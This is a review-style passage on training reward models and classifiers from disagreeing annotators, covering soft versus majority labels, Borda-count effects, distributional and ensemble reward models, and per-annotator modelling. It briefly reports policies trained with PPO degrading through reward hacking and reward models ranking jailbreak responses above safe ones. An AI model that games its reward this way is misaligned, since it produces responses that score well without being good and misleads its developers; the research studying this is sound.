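Even models trained on vote shares are poor at recognising which items people will disagree about. On ChaosNLI, Singh and colleagues found that soft labels raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement from 0.13 to only 0.28. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, found that models trained on soft labels ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones, and were barely better at this than a simple model based on word frequencies. Prompting isn't an easy substitute for training. In *Bridging the Gap* (2025), Muscato, Li and colleagues gave language models a few labelled examples and asked them to predict how annotators would judge offensive posts. The models often missed the full range of views.

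### Slips and convictions

The main objection to soft labels is that they preserve slips as faithfully as convictions. Suppose that a share $s$ of people sincerely prefer the short response, and that every annotator clicks on the wrong response with probability $e$. The expected share of votes for the short response is

$$s(1-e) + (1-s)e$$

If everyone prefers the short response but 10% of clicks are mistakes, the soft label for the short response will approach 90% as votes accumulate. A model trained on that label will correctly predict how often annotators click each response, but its predictions will wrongly imply that 10% of people prefer the long one.

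Supporters of soft labels can reply that majority voting makes the opposite mistake, because it treats sincere minority votes as slips. If slips are rare and sincere disagreement is common, the soft label is much closer to what people want. With the same 10% slip rate, a sincere split of 75 to 25 becomes 70 to 30 in a soft label and 100 to 0 in a majority label. Dissenters are also sometimes right. For the photograph of the deer, the majority label is "dog", but the soft label gives "deer" a probability of 26%.

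This reply is weaker when annotators' slips cluster on particular items. If half the annotators fail to notice that the sieve of Eratosthenes doesn't solve the number theory problem, the soft label for that comparison is 50%, the same as for an even split in taste. Checking the mathematics would help, but a majority vote wouldn't, because its result would be random.

Keeping the votes separate can make sense even if every dissent is an error. In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) assume that each item has one true label, and conclude that training on separate votes is better when annotators err often or are few. Their theorems compare upper limits on a classifier's error rather than the errors themselves. Their experiments support the conclusion, but the networks in *Quantity vs Quality* learned better from majority labels.

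Developers can also train on every vote but give less weight to those from less reliable annotators. Cheng and colleagues analyse a method that first estimates each annotator's reliability and then weights the votes accordingly. In their model, this is as efficient as knowing the reliabilities in advance, provided that the estimates become accurate as the data grow. That condition is hard to meet when annotators differ in their values. Removing suspicious annotators altogether is no safer. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels.

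How much the objection matters depends on how many of the dissenting votes are slips. HateXplain offers some evidence, because its annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs of annotators who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In 58% of these pairs, both annotators highlighted more than half of the words that either had highlighted, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that many of them read the post in the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. However, an annotator who highlighted the right words and then clicked on the wrong label would produce the same data, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that with three annotators per post they cannot rule out mistakes.

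## Reward models that represent disagreement

A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels turns the three-to-one vote for the short necklace response into a reward gap of $\log 3$, or 1.10. It learns the same gap when one response is better by everyone's standards, but so slightly that annotators miss the difference a quarter of the time.

A reward model that gives each response a single number cannot distinguish a slight difference between two responses from a case where a quarter of users firmly object to the winner. The two cases call for different behaviour. When the difference is slight, users lose little whichever response they get, but when a quarter of them object, a language model that always gives the winner always gives those users a response they object to.

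### What the annotators disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read contested comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out why annotators disagreed. They developed ten categories of causes from 100 comparisons in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 new comparisons from each. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
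|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

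Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and errors contribute to no more than a quarter of cases. Disputes over safety are frequent only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). They also had to infer the causes from the responses, so a difference in length does not prove that length decided anyone's vote.

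Ordinary reward models score two responses far apart even when annotators strongly disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2's ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 points where most saw a tie. Where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, the difference was 1.34 points, much closer to the figure for agreement than to the one for ties.

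LLM judges behave similarly. On MultiPref, a judge with a widely used prompt picked a winner in 73.1% of comparisons where annotators agreed and 73.8% of those where they diverged. A benchmark that uses such a judge can therefore penalize a model for taking the minority side of an open question.

### Pooled votes and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. They prove that when a developer pools votes with different hidden contexts, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a score used in voting. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

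For example, suppose a user asks how to physically discipline a pet. One candidate response flatly refuses, another refuses but offers training advice, and a third lists methods. From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank them refusal, advice, list, and the other 40% rank them advice, list, refusal.

| Response | Preferred to the others by | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 60% (advice), 60% (list) | 60% | 0 |
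| Refusal with advice | 40% (refusal), 100% (list) | 70% | 0.31 |
| List of methods | 40% (refusal), 0% (advice) | 20% | −1.24 |

The advice gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators would choose it over the flat refusal, although only 40% do. No set of three scores can reproduce all three vote shares, but at the lowest loss, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, the scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

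In their survey of social choice, Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong but divided support. The advice wins under this count because it is nobody's last choice. If the developer reduces annotators' choices to majority labels before training, training follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The flat refusal then comes first because it wins both of its contests. Choosing between soft and majority labels can therefore change both the response the language model learns to give and the reward model's confidence.

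The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. Without the list of methods, the flat refusal would beat the advice by 60% to 40%. With two near-identical lists, the advice's Borda count would rise to 80%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who like the flat refusal pretended to prefer the list to the advice, the advice's count would fall to 40% and the refusal would win.

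The proof assumes that every pair gets unlimited votes and that each response can have any score. Real reward models are trained on few responses per prompt and have to generalise, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it makes the response one point less useful to the 80% of students who are well off and 50 points more useful to the rest. The average effect is a gain of 9.2 points, but 80% of the votes go against mentioning it. If the poorer students gained only one point, the votes would be the same, but the average effect would be a loss of 0.6 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average usefulness from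 comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda ranking does match that ranking in one important case, when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that finding the policy with the highest average reward across types of user may require information that developers often lack, such as who gave which answer.

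### A mean and a spread

Distributional preference learning, the alternative that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a distribution of rewards to represent how much its value varies with hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, the reward of response A follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then

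$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 75% preference needs a gap between the means of 0.67 times the combined spread (the square root in the formula). The gap could be 0.67 with a combined spread of 1, as for two similar responses, or 6.7 with a spread of 10, as for two responses that people love or hate. A categorical version instead assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels, which allows distributions of any shape.

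The first experiments, in 2023, used a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers did not tell the model which criterion applied to each comparison. The responses explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the combined data, so the model's output revealed that information was missing.

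They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. With the categorical model, ranking responses by average reward raised the rate to 32.1%, but ranking them by the bottom 1% of the distribution, which penalizes responses that do badly under either standard, lowered it to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than with the ordinary model. These results concern models and jailbreaks of that period, and the hidden context was a change of instructions, not a difference between people.

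Zhang and colleagues used real disagreement to test a version of the approach that also learns from the strength of each preference. It treats a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the predicted share of each answer to the annotators' answers. This helps separate the two kinds of three-to-one split. With a mean gap of 0.34 and a combined spread of 0.5, the model predicts 58% ties and only 1% significant preferences. If both numbers are six times as large, it predicts 11% ties and 69% significant preferences, with some favoring each response.

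The table shows results on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset, for models built on Llama-3-8B. Accuracy measures agreement with individual annotators' votes. Detection measures how well a model identifies comparisons where annotators had significant preferences on both sides. It is scored by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen contested comparison as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the Bradley-Terry models, a smaller reward gap counts as a sign of disagreement.

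| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
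| Predicted distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Keeping every vote did not make the Bradley-Terry model more accurate or better at detecting disagreement. The best mean-and-variance model was as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model with majority labels and much better at detecting disagreement. But it also learned from ties and strengths of preference, and the researchers tuned a setting in its detection score on 500 other comparisons. The 2023 method, which learns only from which response won, improved detection less and was barely better than chance at predicting votes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from richer labels.

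An AUROC of 0.615 is also modest. About 11% of MultiPref's comparisons have significant preferences on both sides. If the detection scores for these comparisons and for the rest follow bell curves of equal width, then among the 10% of comparisons that the model rates most contested, about 20% would be such cases. That is nearly twice the base rate, but the other 80% would be false alarms.

A weak detector can still help find material to review. Zhang and colleagues used the model that predicts ratings to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 it predicted to be most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied and others refused, and 8 prompts were ambiguous. They did not read 50 random prompts for comparison.

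### Fixing the scale

Comparisons alone cannot determine how large the spreads are. Fang and colleagues prove that doubling every mean and standard deviation, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all predicted votes unchanged. Doubling has no effect because it doubles both the numerator and the denominator in the formula. The problem is worse in typical preference data, where annotators always compare two responses to the same prompt. The means and standard deviations could then be multiplied by a different number for each prompt without changing the predictions, so a larger spread on one prompt than on another would not show that people disagree more about it.

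Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two quality thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, which they call anchors. Suppose we know the chance $q_1$ that a response's reward exceeds the lower threshold and the chance $q_2$ that it exceeds the higher one. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the matching points on the normal curve, so that $\Phi(z_1)=q_1$ and $\Phi(z_2)=q_2$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu = \tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

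Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If 84% of people find a response at least acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is also 1. If 60% find another response at least acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is again 1 but its standard deviation is 3.9, so people disagree about it much more.

In the experiments, however, Fang and colleagues derived these judgements from scores given by an existing reward model or an LLM judge, not by people. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each response had one score from one source, so the scores contain no information about how much people differ. The fitted spread may instead reflect how hard that score is to predict.

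Adding the anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref improved from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the anchors. Fixing the scale cannot explain this by itself, since doubling all the means and spreads does not change which response has the higher mean. The anchors also contain information from a stronger model. The reward model that supplied the anchors for the best result scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, and the experiments do not include a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same extra labels.

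A developer could get anchors by asking annotators whether each response is acceptable and whether it is good. HelpSteer2's five-point ratings already contain four such thresholds. This may be why the model that predicts the distribution of ratings detected disagreement best in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

### Soft labels against majority labels in reward models

Fang and colleagues also trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels, making theirs one of the few studies to compare the two directly in reward learning. The table gives seven of their comparisons on data from human annotators, including HelpSteer3, a later and larger dataset from NVIDIA. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The scores are for PPE-P, a benchmark of human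 preferences.

| Training data | Parameters | RewardBench accuracy, soft | RewardBench accuracy, majority | Brier score, soft | Brier score, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| MultiPref | 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.234 | 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
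| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.276 | 0.291 |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Neither majority labels nor soft labels consistently gave higher accuracy. Majority labels did better in three of the seven rows and soft labels in four, including both rows with the largest model. Consistent with this, Kaufmann and colleagues found a difference of only 0.2 points in their experiment on MultiPref.

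Soft labels have a clearer advantage in calibration. On MultiPref, every model trained on majority labels had a worse Brier score than a model that always predicts 50%, while the soft-label models scored slightly better than that baseline. The exception is HelpSteer2, where the small model did equally well with either kind of label and the large one did better with majority labels. The study probably understates how much the choice of label matters, because Fang and colleagues discarded comparisons on which annotators split evenly, where a majority label is most arbitrary.

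The labels also affected reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small language model with PPO, and scored its responses with a larger reward model. Soft labels, majority labels and the mean-and-variance model without anchors gave similar results when the reward models only picked the best of several responses. Under PPO, the model with anchors stayed stable, but language models trained with majority labels or the model without anchors quickly got worse. Fang and colleagues attribute this decline to reward hacking, where a policy finds responses that score highly without being good.

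One reason may be that majority labels produce wider reward gaps. Scaling up all rewards by a constant has the same effect as weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Strengthening that penalty when using majority labels might avoid some of the damage, but the experiment did not test this.

### Ratings with more than one peak

A normal distribution has one peak, so it describes two opposed groups of annotators poorly. If half of annotators rate a response 0 and half rate it 4, the mean is 2, a rating nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* that such patterns are common. In HelpSteer2, 43.5% of responses have helpfulness ratings that span at least two points on the five-point scale, and 28.2% have ratings that fall into separate clusters.

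With three to five ratings per response, though, clusters can easily appear by chance. Suppose people's ratings of a response have a single peak, with 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% choosing the five levels, and "separate" means the ratings skip at least one level. Among random sets of three ratings that span at least two points, 68% would have such a gap, compared with 65% in HelpSteer2. The data therefore show that people disagree, but they are weak evidence for opposed camps.

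Wang and colleagues' model places no restriction on the shape of the reward distribution. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a reward, as image generators do with pictures. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of 32 rewards. The predicted distributions had separate peaks, which would suggest opposing camps of annotators, for 63.2% of responses with both high and low ratings, but also for 37.6% of responses where annotators nearly agreed, with ratings spanning at most one point.

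The model predicted the distribution of people's helpfulness ratings more closely than a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness ratings, it was closer than the baseline on one distance measure and further away on two others. The comparison did not include a model that predicts a separate mean and variance for each response, so it does not show that predicting more than one peak helps.

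The spread was most useful when the reward model could abstain. Leaving out the 30% most uncertain decisions raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on RMB, another benchmark. When the model had to rank every response, penalizing uncertain ones added less than 0.4 points.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes the categorical approach and predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. It ties the scale to labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which serve the same purpose as Fang and colleagues' thresholds. Across four model sizes, adding these labels changed the average benchmark score by −0.3 to +0.7 points. This supports the suspicion that most of the accuracy gained from anchors came from the stronger model that supplied them. The labels may still make the scores easier to interpret, because a developer can then check whether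 a response is good as well as whether it beats another.

### A small panel of reward models

Instead of giving each response a distribution of rewards, a developer can train several reward models, each with a consistent point of view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that prefer A equals the share of people who do. For the necklace pair, three of four equally weighted reward models should prefer the short response. If reward model $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, the ensemble's predicted share is

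$$\hat p(A,B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if reward model $j$ prefers A and 0 otherwise. The calibration error is the average squared difference between this share and the true one.

The developer can then train a separate language model on each reward. A chatbot could show users answers from several of these models, let them choose which model to use, or pick a model with probability proportional to its weight. Unlike reward models for named groups or users, the ensemble needs no information about the annotators.

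A small ensemble of reward models is enough for rough calibration. Suppose we could draw $k$ people at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward model. If a share $p$ of the population prefers A, the share of the ensemble that prefers A estimates $p$ with an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one ensemble must do as well as the average, so some ensemble of $1/(4\varepsilon)$ models, rounded up, meets any target squared error $\varepsilon$. Seven models are enough for a typical error of 20 percentage points, and 25 are enough for 10 points. This proves that such an ensemble exists but doesn't provide a way to build it, because nobody can observe a person's complete preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

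Halpern and colleagues also prove that an ensemble can leave out extreme reward models without losing much calibration. A reward model counts as extreme only if its rate of disagreement with people exceeds twice the best single reward model's rate plus a margin. This guarantee is weak when annotators are divided. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators side with the majority, so even the best single model disagrees with at least 37% of votes. With a typical calibration error of 10 points, the margin is at least 30 points, which puts the threshold at 104% or higher, so no reward model could count as extreme.

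They build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first model on the soft labels and each later one on the errors that remain, then adjust the weights. They tested this with Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and a dataset in which ten reward models serve as annotators. On all four, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single model that always picks one winner could achieve. The gains levelled off at about six models.

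That standard is easy to beat. A model that always picks a winner has a squared error of at least 0.0625 on the necklace pair, because it predicts 100% where the true share is 75%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can predict 75% and have no error, but the comparison did not include one. The case for the ensemble depends on how the rewards are used to train language models. A language model trained hard on a single reward gives the winning response almost every time, however well calibrated the reward was. Several language models trained on different rewards would preserve some of the variety, but the experiments did not train them.

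The researchers checked which of 100 candidate responses each reward model ranked first. On whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five reward models all chose cautious, neutral answers that differed in length, tone and emphasis. On the most difficult sport, the first and fifth chose the same answer. The ensemble seems to have picked up differences in style more than in values, as we would expect from the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

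Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble may not correspond to the views that people hold. Suppose that annotators split evenly on every pair among responses A, B and C. Half of them might rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite and nobody's last choice. Or half might rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, so that half like B best and half like it least. Both populations produce the same vote shares, so an ensemble that fits one also fits the other. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know which votes came from the same person.

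## Modelling individual annotators and groups

Perspectivists want developers to keep and use the record of who gave which answer. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue that people can classify the same thing differently without any of them being wrong. If so, a developer who trains on the majority's answer presents the largest group's view as fact, and users can't find out whose opinion the model relies on. The argument extends beyond matters of taste. Basile and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides had a kappa of 0.25, about as low as the figure for preferences in MultiPref.

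Perspectivism has a weak and a strong form. Under weak perspectivism, the developer collects many annotations of each item, preferably from varied people, but reduces them to one label before training. Under strong perspectivism, the developer keeps all the annotations through training and evaluation. By these definitions, weighting votes by the annotators' estimated reliability is weakly perspectivist, and training on soft labels is strongly perspectivist. Other researchers use the word more narrowly. In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) contrast soft labels, which capture how much people disagree, with perspectivist models, which predict what each person would answer.

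Under the strong form, the developer also scores a model against each annotator's own answers instead of majority labels, which can change the score a lot. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) cite a case in which the AUROC for detecting toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the evaluation properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

Basile and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of perspectivism. Each item needs several annotators, most learning algorithms are designed for one label per item, and there is no single right answer to score a model against. They recommend at least 12 annotators for a yes-or-no question, three times as many as in MultiPref.

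### Predicting what each person would answer

Davani and colleagues proposed an influential design in 2022 that gives each annotator a separate small classifier on top of a shared encoder, the part of the network that turns a text into numbers. Each annotator's labels train only that annotator's classifier and the encoder, which therefore learns from everyone.

This design works poorly when each person has labelled few texts. Vitsakis and colleagues tested it on four datasets, and the same network with a single output did better on all of them. One dataset had only 657 training tweets, compared with about 30,000 to 60,000 texts in the datasets Davani and colleagues used. Its annotators, who described themselves as a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man, labelled the tweets for misogyny. The researchers expected the design to do well with such distinct annotators, but its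 F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.58, compared with 0.78 for the single output. Another dataset had more than 800 annotators, who labelled an average of 66 texts each, and there the scores were 0.41 and 0.74.

A developer can instead train one classifier for all annotators and include each annotator's identification number, facts such as age and nationality, or both in the input. A third design uses a large language model and needs no training. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put ten of an annotator's earlier labels into the prompt and asked the model to label a new text as that person would.

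The models reproduced individual annotators' habits. In a dataset where people rated from −5 to 5 how closely two questions matched, one annotator often gave a zero where colleagues gave negative ratings. The models also did this when imitating that annotator, but never when imitating two colleagues who rarely used zero. They were worse at predicting disagreement over texts that look straightforward. In one example, someone reminisces online about coins that were once enough to live on for a day, and another user replies "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found the reply ironic, though the irony is easy to miss.

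Gordon and colleagues let a developer choose whose judgement counts. Their model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment for toxicity. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median across juries. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. Because the model represents individuals rather than groups, two jurors from the same group can disagree.

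When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white people as the dataset did, and their choices changed 14% of classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on aggregated labels. The model also predicted the aggregated labels better, with an average error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Basile and colleagues had asked whether developers should combine votes before training or predict them separately and then combine the predictions, and this result favours the second approach.

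Some of the improvement for individuals may come simply from accounting for people who rate everything as more toxic than others do. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding one fixed number per annotator to a model's predictions made them far more accurate.

### LeWiDi-2025

The broadest test of these designs is a competition called Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi). *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The two tasks were to predict the distribution of votes on each item and to predict each annotator's own answer. The table shows errors on the second task for the four datasets. For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong answers. For the two rating scales, it is the average distance from the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale's length. The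 baseline always gives the most common answer.

| What annotators judged | Answers | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Lowest error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 to 6 | 872 | 37 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, in nine languages | yes or no | 506 | 186 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions match | −5 to 5 | 4 | 500 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | one or more of three labels | 4 | 483 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

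On irony, only the overall winner beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, and it made 27 fewer mistakes per thousand answers. The errors on the last two datasets are much lower, but each has only 50 test items and the same four annotators throughout. These annotators also wrote their reasons, which Leonardelli and colleagues credit for some of the success. In Ignatev and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, however, adding the reasons to the prompt reduced errors by only one or two percentage points.

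The baseline ignores the text, so beating it doesn't show that knowing the annotator helped. The teams' own experiments are better evidence. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's past labels greatly improved its predictions, while demographic facts made almost no difference. Another team fine-tuned a smaller model without such examples, and demographic facts did improve its predictions, especially nationality and ethnicity. Demographics may be a weak substitute for knowing how someone has answered before.

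The same three teams ranked highest in both tasks, and all three produced their vote distributions by pooling predictions for individual annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that understanding annotators helps predict the distribution. But these teams also differed from the rest in their models and training. On irony, a team that used no information about annotators and trained directly on the distribution of votes tied for first in the distribution task.

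Every annotator in the test sets had also appeared in the training data, so the competition measured how well models predict the labels of annotators they were trained on. Most users of a deployed chatbot, however, have never labelled anything for its developer.

### Majority, soft and per-annotator training

Two 2026 studies trained the same networks on majority labels, on soft labels and with one output per annotator. Muhumuza and colleagues (June) studied HateXplain, and *What Majority Labels Hide* (November) covers 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for sexist and non-sexist comments. The Arabic figures are averages over two encoders, each trained separately on the three dialects.

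| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| HateXplain, accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Arabic, Macro-F1 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.755 |
| Arabic, average error in the predicted share of "sexist" votes | 25 points | 24 points | 24 points |

For HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, then averaged the outputs to classify each test post. On contested posts that the majority called offensive, its accuracy was 25%, compared with 45% for a model trained on majority labels. The per-annotator model was less confident in its mistakes. When it misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its confidence averaged 50%, compared with 71% for the majority-label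 model. But averaging outputs that differ automatically lowers confidence. The researchers note that it can also hide minority views that individual outputs have learned. They scored the average against the majority label, so the experiment doesn't show how well each output predicts its own annotator.

The Arabic study offers better conditions, because the same three native speakers labelled every comment in their dialect, more than 2,000 each. The gains were still small. No difference in Macro-F1 between majority labels and either alternative was statistically clear. Predictions of vote shares clearly improved in only four of 16 comparisons and clearly worsened in one. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments but mostly moved them further away on unanimous ones.

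These annotators were careful, and each was right on at least 95% of the hidden check items with obvious answers. Yet the share of comments they called sexist ranged from 33% to 55% among the three Moroccans, so they probably used different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra eight of an annotator's labels and asked it to answer as that person would. Compared with asking only whether the comment was sexist, this reduced its errors in predicting the labels of individual Saudi and Egyptian annotators. For the Moroccans, who differed most from one another, it raised the error rate from 20.6% to 23.7%.

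### Classes of items and classes of people

Modelling every annotator separately requires many labels from each one. A developer can reduce that number by assuming that annotators fall into a few groups whose members have similar outlooks. This is a latent class model, like the Dawid-Skene model, but its hidden classes are groups of annotators instead of groups of items.

Suppose ten annotators compare a concise response with a thorough one on many prompts. Seven always choose the concise response and three always choose the thorough one. Two different models fit these votes perfectly. Under the Dawid-Skene model, initialised from the majority vote, the concise response is better every time and three annotators are always wrong. Under a model with two classes of people, seven annotators value brevity, three value detail, and nobody has made a mistake.

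To write the second model down, let $\eta_g$ be the share of people in group $g$ and $r_g$ the group's reward. If annotator $m$ has chosen response $y_i^+$ over $y_i^-$ in each of $n$ comparisons, the chance of this set of choices is

$$P(\text{choices of } m) = \sum_g \eta_g \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r_g(y_i^+) - r_g(y_i^-)\big)$$

This model multiplies the probabilities of one annotator's votes across comparisons, assuming that the votes are independent once we know the annotator's group. The Dawid-Skene model instead multiplies the probabilities of different annotators' votes on one item. It therefore needs several votes on each item, whereas a model of groups can be fitted with one vote per comparison, as in many preference datasets, provided that the same people judged many comparisons and the dataset identifies them.

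A few votes from each person can be enough to identify their group if the groups are distinct. Suppose two equally large groups have opposite tastes, and people choose their own group's favourite 80% of the time. After one vote for a concise response, there is an 80% chance that the annotator belongs to the group that values brevity. After five votes, four of them for concise responses, the chance is 98.5%. If the groups agree on most comparisons, far more votes are needed, since only the comparisons that divide the groups are informative.

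### Mixtures of reward models

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to reward learning. It fixes the number of groups in advance and starts with one reward model for each. An EM algorithm then alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that makes all of that person's choices most probable and retraining each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it. The method needs no demographic information, but it does need a record of which choices came from the same person. It could therefore be used on MultiPref, which has about 180 votes per annotator, but not on HelpSteer2, which has no annotator identities.

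Learning a separate reward for each group does not settle which group's reward a shared language model should be trained on. Chakraborty and colleagues train the model to maximise the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

In a test of the method, GPT-4 played annotators whose instructions gave them one of two opposing preferences. With 60 such annotators, the algorithm had sorted every one into the right group after four rounds. An ordinary reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, 49% when the other group was twice as large, and 42% when it was ten times as large.

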